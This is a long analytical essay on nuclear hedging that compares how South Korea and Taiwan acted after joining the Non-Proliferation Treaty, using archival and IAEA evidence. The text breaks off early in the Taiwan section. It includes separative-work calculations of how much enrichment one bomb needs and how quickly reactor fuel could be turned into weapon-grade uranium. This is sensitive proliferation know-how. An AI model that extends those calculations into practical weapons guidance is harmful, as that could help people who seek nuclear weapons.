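# Did states coerced into nuclear restraint hedge more than states that renounced weapons voluntarily?

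## How coercion and hedging can be defined and measured

Nuclear hedging means deliberately keeping a fairly quick route to nuclear weapons open without building any. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) count some thirty states that explored acquiring the bomb between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of those that came near it stopped short or turned back. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, legally commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

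The United States threatened to withdraw protection, trade, finance or reactor fuel from some governments unless they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stopped weapons work. Other governments gave up the option of nuclear weapons with little open pressure. Evidence from South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and Canada can help show whether the threatened governments afterwards kept more of the means to build nuclear weapons.

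Washington mostly threatened governments that it suspected of wanting the bomb, and a government that wants the bomb will probably hedge whether or not anyone threatens it. Because of this selection effect, more hedging among the threatened states would be weak evidence that threats cause hedging. A fair test needs, at least, definitions of coercion and hedging that do not presuppose the answer, and the same kinds of evidence for every state.

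### What the treaty forbids and what it allows

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the United Nations' copy of the text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive nuclear explosives, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, it also accepts safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, members have an "inalienable right" under Article IV to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

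The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" do not appear in the text. A member may run either of these industrial processes, which yield material for bombs, if the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can account for the material.

The drafters also did not define "manufacture". According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), they settled on a test of purpose, named after William Foster, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Under this test, facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would point to a breach. The same centrifuge hall can therefore be lawful in one country and a violation in another, depending on what its owners intend. Inspectors are poorly placed to determine intent. Levite and Dalton describe the IAEA's job as checking that a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. No international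 body has a mandate to investigate warheads or delivery systems.

In February 1966 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks, likened the path to the bomb to a long ladder and asked on which rung it was reasonable and feasible to put the block. Prohibiting only the final act of manufacture "would seem to come late", she said in a speech quoted in the teaching slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). The Non-Proliferation Treaty still put the block near the top. Levite and Dalton explain this as a concession needed for agreement, since many believed that governments tempted by the bomb would formally renounce it only if they could keep a weapons option for an extreme emergency. A state can therefore hedge while fully complying with the treaty.

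Article X lets a member leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the drafters took the core of this clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The drafters added a requirement that the departing state notify the UN Security Council and identify the events. But the state still decides for itself whether those events justify leaving, and it keeps the plants and trained staff that it built up lawfully as a member.

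North Korea, which left in 2003, is the only member to have broken out openly in this way, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. On 12 November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, called for a review of whether to leave the treaty, citing repeated threats against the country's nuclear capability, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported (刁 and 沙达提, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*).

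### Two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one alone. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, use fuel at around 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90. Modern plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them together. The same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapon material.

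The other way to obtain bomb material is from a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. Plutonium from an ordinary power station is not ideal for weapons, since only 50 to 60 per cent of it is the preferred isotope, plutonium-239. But it will work even in a first-generation bomb, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. But it spares a state the need for an enrichment plant, particularly if its reactors are of the Canadian heavy-water type, which run on natural uranium.

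How far does a civilian enrichment plant carry its owner towards a bomb? The standard measure of enrichment effort, and of a plant's capacity, is the separative work unit (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted waste, known as tails. Write xf, xp and xt for the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium-235 disappears along the way, so

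F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

and the separative work is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)].

The function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate, so it tracks how thoroughly the plant has sorted the atoms. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the tails, the formulas reproduce Holdren's figures:

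| | Fuel for a large reactor, one year | Implosion bomb | Gun-type bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 share | 5% | 93% | 93% |
| Natural uranium per kg of product | 11.75 kg | 232 kg | 232 kg |
| SWU per kg of product | 7.29 | 202 | 202 |
| Product needed | 20,000 kg | 25 kg | 50 kg |
| Total work | about 146,000 SWU | about 5,000 SWU | about 10,000 SWU |

An implosion bomb squeezes its uranium with explosives, so it needs less than a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. A plant that can feed one large reactor (1,000 megawatts) could instead do the enrichment for about 29 implosion bombs a year, or about 15 gun-type bombs. *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, gives nearly the same reactor figure, 140,000 separative work units (SWU), and attributes it to today's higher enrichment levels. Less enriched fuel takes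 less work, and a plant sized for it, at 110,000 SWU a year, could do the enrichment for 22 implosion bombs.

A state with a stock of finished reactor fuel can make bomb-grade uranium much faster. Most of the enrichment work goes into the first few per cent, when the plant still has to process a large mass of uranium-238. By Holdren's calculation, 71 per cent of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is already complete at 5 per cent enrichment, and each kilogram of bomb material then takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and 58 SWU. A bomb containing 25 kilograms would therefore take roughly 490 kilograms of fuel, a fortieth of one reactor's yearly supply, and 1,450 SWU, or about four days of the plant's output. This is a theoretical minimum, since operators would lose time rearranging the centrifuges. They would also still have to build the weapon, for which Holdren cites estimates of a month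 to a year.

The size of an enrichment plant is therefore an unreliable sign of its owner's intentions. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, but even the lower figure was enough, in theory, for six gun-type bombs a year or about twice as many implosion bombs. A very large commercial plant could produce material for even more bombs, yet its owner may only plan to sell fuel.

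### Latency needs no intention, hedging does

This kind of capacity is called nuclear latency. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, whether or not it plans or wants to. Every state that hedges successfully is therefore latent, but many latent states do not hedge. Levite and Dalton use the term more narrowly, for nuclear capabilities that accumulate as an unintended by-product of other programs, so a state stops being latent once it starts deliberately preserving the option to build a weapon. Sagan's definition is easier to apply to historical cases because researchers can usually establish that a state owned a reprocessing plant well before they can establish why.

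Hedging requires intention as well as capability. Levite's 2003 article *Never Say Never Again* singled out hedging as a strategy in its own right and placed it "between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". In Levite's later, fuller definition with Dalton, a hedging state develops the capabilities it needs to build nuclear weapons but chooses, for the time being, to go no further. The capability must be acquired on purpose, so a country with a reprocessing plant and no thought of weapons is not hedging, and neither is a country assembling warheads, because it has not chosen to wait. Levite and Dalton put the "threshold" state at the advanced end of hedging. Such a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to make it.

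Political scientists have mismeasured even the technical half. They long relied on industrial stand-ins for latency, such as the production of steel, nitric acid and cars. Sagan found that one widely used data set ranked Trinidad and Tobago's latency above North Korea's in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb. A better measure is a state's facilities for making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs.

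By that standard, five of the six states looked alike in the 1970s. *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study that Sagan reviews, estimated how long various countries would need to build a first bomb. The team, led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, judged that West Germany, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden had full access to fissile material and would need about a year. South Korea, which had reactors but no means of extracting plutonium, would need four. These figures are rough because the team extrapolated from American experience and, as Sagan objects, made no allowance for politics. Latency alone cannot answer the question, since Taiwan, where the United States intervened to stop weapons work, fell into the same class as Canada, which had no weapons program.

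Identifying hedging therefore depends on evidence of purpose, which is scarcer. Commentators sometimes just assert a state's purpose. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, lists Germany and the Netherlands among latent states with no intention of building weapons, but offers little support beyond their compliance with safeguards, and hedging states can comply too. Sagan, following the scholar Itty Abraham, points out that some governments may have no settled purpose because they are undecided or divided about the bomb, and calls this "nuclear ambivalence". Levite and Dalton recommend reading signs together, because no single one is reliable, and asking whether the scale, sequence and commercial logic of each activity fit the peaceful purpose the state gives for it.

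### Two scales for the six cases

The pressure scale consists of four questions: whether anyone made a specific threat, who made it, whether it concerned entry into the treaty or a particular program, and whether the state's conduct changed afterwards.

A threat is specific if it identifies something the state stands to lose, such as a security guarantee (a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend it), a loan, trade or reactor fuel. If the record contains such a threat and the state then joined a nonproliferation agreement or stopped its weapons work, its restraint counts as coerced. If the record contains only argument, reassurance or reward, the restraint counts as low-pressure. "Low-pressure" is more accurate than "voluntary" because a government can face a good deal of persuasion without being threatened. Coercion requires a change in conduct after the threat because a government may ignore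 a threat, or may have changed course before it arrived.

The hedging scale covers what a state did after entering the treaty, and it has four signs.

| Sign | What counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Plants built, ordered or seriously planned, and their capacity compared with the reactors they could serve | Energy needs or exports may justify even a very large plant |
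| 2. Secret or undeclared work | Experiments or facilities that a state hid from the IAEA or from its allies | Investigators look hardest at states already under suspicion |
| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Cabinet papers, official studies, remarks by ministers | Open archives yield more papers than closed ones, and a study is not yet a policy |
| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Forgoing enrichment or reprocessing, granting wider inspection rights, sharing ownership of plants | An ally may have imposed the limit |

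The first three signs are evidence of hedging, and the fourth is evidence against it. Each can be strong, partial or absent. Adding them into one score would give false precision, because a gram of plutonium separated in secret and an industrial plant under inspection can't be measured on the same scale. Under the definition, sign 1 alone establishes only latency. A finding of hedging also requires evidence of purpose, which usually comes from sign 2 or 3.

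Japan, which is not among the six, illustrates the scale. It has had reprocessing technology since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton estimate that it could probably build a weapon within months, so sign 1 is strong. Sign 3 is partial. *Policy Implications of Nuclear Hedging* (Dalton 2019) reports that Japanese governments have several times ordered studies of whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and that public reporting suggests they took the matter no further each time. Dalton reports no secret work in Japan and describes the country as complying with its obligations. Dalton judges that Japanese leaders have not turned latency into more active hedging. The scale supports that judgment, though the studies leave some doubt.

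### Entry under threat and a halt after entry

The pressure scale separates threats over treaty entry from threats over a weapons program because the two can support different conclusions. South Korea ratified the treaty because an ally had threatened it, so its later conduct on the hedging scale could be a reaction to that threat. Taiwan's history is closer to that of a state that joins early without being threatened, works towards a weapon as a member, and stops when an ally finds out. In that case the hedging prompted the threat, and counting it as a product of coercion would reverse cause and effect. For a halt of that kind, the useful comparison is between the state's conduct before and after the intervention.

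The two kinds of threat also affect different signs of hedging. A government that gives in to a threat over treaty entry accepts inspectors, but it may still build enrichment and reprocessing plants under Article IV. A government that gives in to a threat over its program often has to cancel or dismantle those plants. It may then score low on sign 1 while remaining as interested in the bomb as before, so its later experiments and private papers are better evidence than its missing facilities. Some states face both kinds of threat at different times, and each threat then needs its own date and its own before-and-after comparison.

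## South Korea's ratification under pressure and its later undeclared experiments

South Korea signed the NPT in July 1968 but did not ratify it until the spring of 1975, when Canada forced it to by threatening to withhold reactors. At the time, President Park Chung-hee was running a secret weapons program and was about to buy a French plant that could supply it with plutonium. The United States then set out to stop the purchase.

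### From troop withdrawal to weapons program

Park's interest in the bomb grew out of doubts about American protection. In January 1968 North Korean commandos attacked his residence, the Blue House, and an American envoy afterwards refused to promise automatic retaliation for another attack. In March 1970 the Nixon administration decided to remove one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, which would cut the force from about 61,000 troops to 40,000. Park had sent some 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam and had expected that contribution to keep the American troops in place, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018). Vice President Spiro Agnew added to Park's doubts that August by declaring in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

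By then Park's government had set up two defence agencies to look into nuclear weapons, and in 1972 it began a program in earnest, called Project 890. The number of American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed the same throughout, which Lanoszka takes as evidence that allies judge a security guarantee more by the soldiers on their territory than by the warheads. The program's starting date is not quite settled, because according to a 1978 CIA report, which *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* summarises, Park authorised the work only in late 1974, aiming for a long-term nuclear option.

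Project 890 needed plutonium, and South Korea could not reprocess American-supplied fuel without American consent. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, use Korean archives to trace the search for another source. Seoul approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972 but failed because Washington objected. In May it turned to France's atomic energy commission, which was keen to export, and the two sides exchanged a memorandum in October 1974. Seoul contracted with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant on 12 April 1975. Meanwhile, it wanted two kinds of heavy-water reactor from Canada: the CANDU, which generates electricity, and the smaller NRX, a research reactor that gives its operator more control over the quality of the plutonium.

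American officials began to piece together evidence of South Korea's nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 1974. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) includes a declassified secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. According to the report, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. American analysts thought 1980 was more likely, and a January 1975 study allowed ten years for developing a weapon and the missiles to carry it.

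### Canada's condition

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made using a reactor that Canada had supplied years earlier with almost no safeguards. Canada then tightened its export terms. O'Mahoney links the ratifications by Italy, Japan and South Korea over the next two years to pressure from the treaty's supporters in Canada and the United States after the Indian test.

South Korea faced a specific threat, the possible loss of a CANDU reactor sale from Canada. According to the Wilson Center, the country's foreign minister first suggested on a visit to Ottawa in November 1974 that Seoul might ratify the treaty if Canada made this a precondition for the sale. On 20 January 1975 Canada announced that it would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that Park's ministers advised him on 23 January to accept, and that he agreed on 7 March. The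 National Assembly approved the treaty that month. Burr dates the ratification to April, when Seoul completed the formalities.

The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had also been pressing for ratification. But a Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had decided to ratify "largely because of Canadian pressure in connection with the CANDU reactor sale". Canadians had an obvious interest in claiming credit, though records from both Seoul and Ottawa support the claim.

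South Korea did not give up its weapons program when it joined the treaty. The program had relied on the plutonium route since 1972 and was to include heavy-water reactors, which ratification helped South Korea obtain. Park signed the French reprocessing contract five weeks after he agreed to ratify. In June he told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop a nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

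Canada did limit what its reactor could contribute. It broke off talks on the NRX and demanded control over the CANDU's used fuel. South Korean negotiators deleted the paragraph containing this demand from the draft agreement, but Sneider reported in *U.S. Embassy Seoul telegram 4902* that the Canadians would insist on restoring it. By November, Canada had secured a veto over reprocessing.

### What Washington threatened and offered

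The French plant was small, but running continuously it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Kissinger hesitated before opposing it. His staff warned him in July 1975 that South Korea would still have reasons to want a bomb even if the deal fell through. They proposed instructions, which Lodal and Elliott summarise in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, for the embassy to ask Seoul to drop the plant and point out that a pending American loan for its Kori-2 power reactor was at risk.

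Sneider delivered the message from August onwards, but South Korean ministers refused. They said the plant was for study and training, the IAEA would inspect it, and Japan was buying a much larger one from France without having joined the treaty. Sneider replied that Japan was "not on the DMZ", the fortified strip between the two Koreas. He reported to Washington that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". On 23 October the acting foreign minister told him that cancelling was impossible.

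In November, two of Kissinger's senior advisers, Habib and Lord (1975), set out a harder line in *Korean Reprocessing*. They proposed the following terms, which Kissinger approved at the start of December.

| Threatened | Offered | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 | Help with making low-enriched reactor fuel | Breaking existing contracts, such as fuel supply for Kori-1 and Kori-2 |
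| Refusing consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel | Training, and more access to less sensitive technology | Ending all private nuclear trade |
| Possible harm to future nuclear cooperation between the governments | Enrichment and reprocessing services, and support for a multinational plant in East Asia | Threats to the political and security relationship |

The distinction between the first and third columns was less clear than it looks. The draft talking points warned that if others came to believe South Korea could produce and separate plutonium by itself, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". A government that already feared abandonment would probably have taken this as a threat, whatever the drafters intended.

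Within weeks Seoul was bargaining, and in December it asked for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it could expect if it cancelled the French plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). According to a cable that the US State Department (1976) relayed to Ottawa on 14 January, the deputy prime minister, Nam, was worried because the deadline for signing the CANDU agreement was 26 January and Canada had started to object strongly to the plant. Nam asked for more time and for assurances about American help. Sneider answered that there would be no follow-up talks until Seoul had decided to cancel.

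Seoul gave way before the deadline. It announced that it was postponing the plant indefinitely and signed the CANDU agreement on 26 January 1976 (Yoon, 2008). History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt a "knockout blow". Park suspended the rest of the weapons program in December.

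### How much the threats explain

Scholars often cite South Korea as proof that American coercion works. Lanoszka calls that view "largely correct" in this case but thinks it is overstated. The program was young and depended on imports, so it was an easy target. The effective leverage was economic and technological, since South Korea needed American credit, reactors and uranium. The Ford administration also combined its threats with reassurance by shelving further troop cuts, which addressed the reason Park had wanted a bomb.

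Lanoszka found no document to support the claim in several histories, based on interviews given decades later, that Washington also threatened to end the alliance. The closest is an undated note by the British ambassador in Seoul, who recorded Sneider as saying he had orders to threaten Park with the loss of all economic aid and the removal of American nuclear weapons from Korea. These threats go well beyond what Habib and Lord proposed. Either the instructions became harsher later or Sneider was exaggerating, and some of the relevant American records are still closed.

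Choi and Lee focus instead on France, the seller. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile technology but did not want to be seen cancelling a French contract on American orders, so he delayed approving the plant. In December 1975 a senior Korean atomic official met the French company in Japan to ask about the delay, and learned that the French president doubted South Korea's peaceful intentions. Seoul concluded that France would never deliver the plant.

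This account makes the Kori-2 credits less important but the episode no less coercive, because Washington had also been pressing Paris. It also fits the timing better. Sneider had told the South Koreans in September that they were jeopardising the loan, and they held out for months. They gave in once the French delay and the Canadian deadline coincided with a tougher American approach. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but it seems unlikely that the threat to the loan would have been enough if France had been willing to build the plant.

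Lanoszka's strongest evidence comes from after the weapons program was halted. Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea. In November, the month he won, Park reportedly told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry on a full scale but "without making much noise". A new institute for reprocessing and fuel research opened in December, just as Park suspended the weapons program. Two years later the CIA reported that officials in the nuclear research community believed some work should continue "to keep Seoul's nuclear option open". Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal.

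Coercion therefore took away the plant but did not end South Korea's interest. The loss of the plant is probably why the Wohlstetter team estimated in 1977 that South Korea was four years from a bomb and the other five countries about one year. Park was assassinated in 1979, and Chun Doo-hwan became president in 1980. Chun closed the institutes connected with nuclear weapons and missiles in 1982, according to Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (2020).

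### The experiments disclosed in 2004

That same year, scientists in Seoul dissolved irradiated uranium to separate plutonium and did not tell the IAEA. The experiment came to light only in 2004, along with several others. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, describes them. Most of the work took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI).

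| Years | Undeclared work | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | Chemical enrichment, aimed at 3 per cent reactor fuel | 700 g of natural uranium oxide used; a very small product reached only 0.72 per cent |
| 1981–82 | Plutonium separation | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium irradiated; about 0.7 g of plutonium produced in it |
| 1980s | Conversion of natural uranium to metal | About 154 kg of metal |
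| 2000 | Laser enrichment | 200 mg of uranium, 10.2 per cent enriched on average and up to 77 per cent |

For the plutonium experiment, the scientists placed an assembly of five fuel pins in a research reactor for 82 days, then dissolved it in April and May 1982. The amount of plutonium they recovered is unclear. Seoul said it had obtained only a mixed solution, which probably contained less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. The inspectors thought the equipment, though rudimentary, could have recovered small amounts of pure plutonium.

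The laser method uses light tuned to affect uranium-235 atoms but not other uranium isotopes. South Korea began with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal, which it had produced domestically and never declared. The runs in 2000 came at the end of at least ten related experiments since 1993, which included evaporating uranium and measuring how it absorbs light.

The experiments produced far too little material for a bomb. The plutonium was roughly a ten-thousandth of what one Nagasaki-type weapon needs. The enriched uranium weighed 0.2 grams, compared with the 25 kilograms in an implosion bomb, and most of it was far below weapon grade.

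In November 1997, IAEA inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the research reactor's shielded laboratory. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation when they raised the matter in 1999, but did so in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first. In December 2002 and April 2003, it also refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre. The Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, came into force for South Korea in February 2004. The government admitted the laser enrichment that August, when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol.

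South Korea told the inspectors that the government had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them. It said that only the president of KAERI had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists, and that scientific curiosity was the only motive for the plutonium experiment.

ElBaradei called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern. The IAEA's Board of Governors agreed on 26 November 2004, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and asked ElBaradei to report further "as appropriate". The Board's published conclusion contains no finding of non-compliance and no referral to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 2004).

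### A state hedge or scientists acting alone

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls this outcome a free pass and blames South Korean lobbying. It quotes David Albright, a physicist who tracks nuclear programs, as concluding that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons".

Albright's "someone" may or may not have been in the government. The best evidence that the state was hedging is its inaccurate records. At the end of May 1982, South Korea's inventory listed the fuel assembly as in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea told the IAEA that the same assembly had been discarded and never irradiated. The government, not a handful of researchers, owed the IAEA accurate reports, and the government refused the visits twenty years later. However, those visits were voluntary at the time,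 and officials may have passed on whatever KAERI told them.

The most alarming figures are weaker evidence of weapons intent than they seem. About 98 per cent of the plutonium was plutonium-239, which is purer than weapon designers need, but any brief irradiation produces that result, whatever its purpose. The 77 per cent figure was the highest enrichment level reached within a fifth of a gram of uranium.

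The duration of the work weakens the claim that scientists acted alone. Curiosity might explain one experiment, but it is a poor explanation for two decades of unreported work on both routes to bomb material, some of it after the two Koreas promised in a 1992 declaration not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. However, a government serious about keeping a weapons option would presumably have wanted more than milligrams, and the inspectors found no sign that anyone had scaled the work up.

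Of the experiments, the plutonium one looks most like a leftover of Park's program. It began about three years after the CIA reported that nuclear officials wanted to keep the option open, and researchers can hold on to such an aim without orders from the president. There is no comparable evidence of purpose for the laser work. KAERI was also developing lasers to separate other elements, and its scientists may have tried uranium simply because they could.

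### Enrichment and submarines since 2025

American limits on South Korean enrichment and reprocessing outlasted Park by decades. Choi and Lee describe the two countries' current nuclear cooperation agreement, concluded in 2015, as allowing reprocessing, and enrichment up to 20 per cent. Lanoszka, writing in 2018, says that South Korea's agreements with Washington still bar it from having a reprocessing capability. The descriptions differ because the agreement could allow both activities, but only with American consent.

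Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung went further at their summit in Gyeongju in October 2025. In a joint fact sheet the following month, the United States said it supported the process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the existing agreement and American law. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work on ways to obtain fuel for them. The fact sheet gave no date for enrichment or reprocessing and specified no plant. Formal talks opened only in June 2026 and have moved slowly since.

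The submarines need separate legal arrangements because the 2015 agreement covers only peaceful uses. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not naval reactors, so standard safeguards agreements let a member withdraw material from routine inspection while it serves as submarine fuel. If South Korea had both an enrichment plant and nuclear submarines, it could lawfully keep some enriched uranium outside routine inspection.

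In July 2026 the United States reached a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors. Seoul, which has long compared its own terms with Japan's, can now compare them with Saudi Arabia's too. If Washington allows Riyadh any enrichment, it will find it hard to deny the same to South Korea, an ally with some two dozen reactors. Strict Saudi terms would make it easier for Washington to keep limiting South Korean enrichment.

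Seoul officially justifies enrichment and reprocessing by the need to secure its fuel supply, which is a reasonable argument for enrichment. South Korea buys all its enrichment services abroad. Twenty large reactors, each requiring 140,000 SWU a year, need about 2.8 million SWU annually. A plant that met only a tenth of this demand would make commercial sense as insurance, but it could instead do the enrichment for more than fifty implosion bombs a year. The fuel argument for reprocessing is weaker. In January 1976 Nam told Sneider that even the science minister, who had defended the French plant, now accepted that the cost was prohibitive. Today supporters of reprocessing can at least point to the used fuel piling up at power stations.

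The North Korean threat better explains the submarines and public opinion. North Korea has had the bomb since 2006. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own weapons if the danger grew, and a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, found that about three in four South Koreans favoured doing so. Such polls usually measure approval of the idea and give little indication of how many people would still support it if it led to sanctions or a break with Washington. Lee's government rules out building a bomb.

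Resentment of the old limits is harder to measure, but it has a long history. In September 1977, twenty months after Seoul cancelled its French plant, the Carter administration agreed to let Japan start up a reprocessing plant at Tokai. South Korea had by then ratified the treaty and accepted inspections, as Japan had, but it was not given the same permission.

One way to tell whether Seoul is motivated mainly by fuel needs or by security or status is to see whether it would accept a shared plant. A country worried mainly about fuel could accept a share in a plant abroad, or joint ownership of one at home. In 1975 Washington offered to support a multinational plant, but KAERI's leaders insisted on a laboratory of their own. If South Korea again insists on full national control when a shared plant would secure its fuel, then security or status probably matters more to it than its official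 justification suggests.

### South Korea on the two scales

South Korea faced both kinds of threat within a year, one over the treaty and one over its program.

| Pressure scale | Treaty entry | Reprocessing plant and weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | Loss of the Canadian reactor sale | Loss of $249 million in credits, and damage to nuclear cooperation |
| Who made it | Canada, while the United States also urged ratification | The United States, with Canada tying its reactor sale to the same demand |
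| Conduct afterwards | Ratification about three months later | Plant cancelled in January 1976, program suspended that December |
| Result | Coerced | Coerced |

| Hedging scale, after entry | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Strong until January 1976, absent since | The French contract; no plant built |
| 2. Secret or undeclared work | Strong | Project 890 until December 1976; the experiments of 1979 to 2000 |
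| 3. Statements and papers on keeping the option | Strong in the 1970s, partial since | Park's 1975 interview, the CIA's 1978 report, Yoon's remark |
| 4. Limits beyond the treaty's minimum | Partial | The 1992 declaration and the Additional Protocol; American consent rules do not count as Seoul's own choice |

This evidence indicates that South Korea hedged after it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for the first twenty months it was arguably doing more than hedging. American officials disagreed about whether it was seeking a bomb or only the ability to make one at short notice, which is hedging in the strict sense. In November 1975 the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the goal was one or the other. The evidence of hedging from 1977 onward is thinner and comes mostly from inside the research establishment.

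Park started Project 890 about three years before Canada's ultimatum, in response to the withdrawal of American troops, so the threats of 1975 cannot have created his interest in a bomb. His successors may have learned from those threats to keep quiet about their own interest, though no document shows this.

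## Taiwan's early adherence and the American halts of its weapons work

Taiwan joined the NPT before anyone threatened it. Its government, the Republic of China, still held China's seat at the United Nations when it signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature (*Signatories to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1971). It ratified in January 1970. American officials began to threaten its nuclear supplies in 1973, and in 1988 they made it close the reactor at the centre of a secret weapons program.

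The American interventions enforced a promise Taipei had already made, so Taiwan's entry into the treaty and the later halts need separate scores. Counting Taiwan only as a state that joined freely would make its restraint after 1988 look voluntary, although Washington had imposed much of it.

### Little pressure at entry

In 1968 the State Department told American embassies by telegram to encourage their host governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the first day. The drive was general, and Taiwan does not seem to have needed much persuading. The US arms control agency's history of the period, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), has a chapter on nine "problem countries", which include West Germany, Japan and Israel but not Taiwan.

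US officials already knew about the weapons work. In June 1966 a well-connected historian, Hsu Cho-yun, told the American embassy that President Chiang Kai-shek was personally driving a nuclear weapons program, according to *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999). When the embassy wanted to block a West German reactor sale the following year, the State Department replied that possible weapons research did not matter as long as the IAEA inspected the reactor. In March 1971, a year after Taiwan ratified the NPT, a State Department official wrote to a colleague in Taipei that they could all take comfort in the program's inefficiency.

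Taiwan entered the treaty under little pressure, though two facts complicate this picture. Chiang dropped the West German reactor after his science adviser, Wu Ta-you, warned him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. Fear of American pressure was therefore influencing Taiwan before the pressure began. And in 1969, between signature and ratification, the Nixon administration vetoed the sale of an American reprocessing plant to Taiwan. But refusing to sell something is different from threatening to take something away, and no known document links either episode to the treaty.

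Taiwan's reasons for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty are less clear. Its government was losing diplomatic recognition to Beijing and may have welcomed a chance to sign as China. Membership also probably made it easier to buy reactors.

### From China's test to a plutonium route

China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. That month, officials in Taipei told American visitors that people feared three small bombs could destroy Keelung, Taipei and Kaohsiung. They said an ordinary citizen would take little comfort in knowing that the United States would retaliate afterwards. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* cites a CIA estimate that directly links the Chinese test to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military research centre that ran the weapons program.

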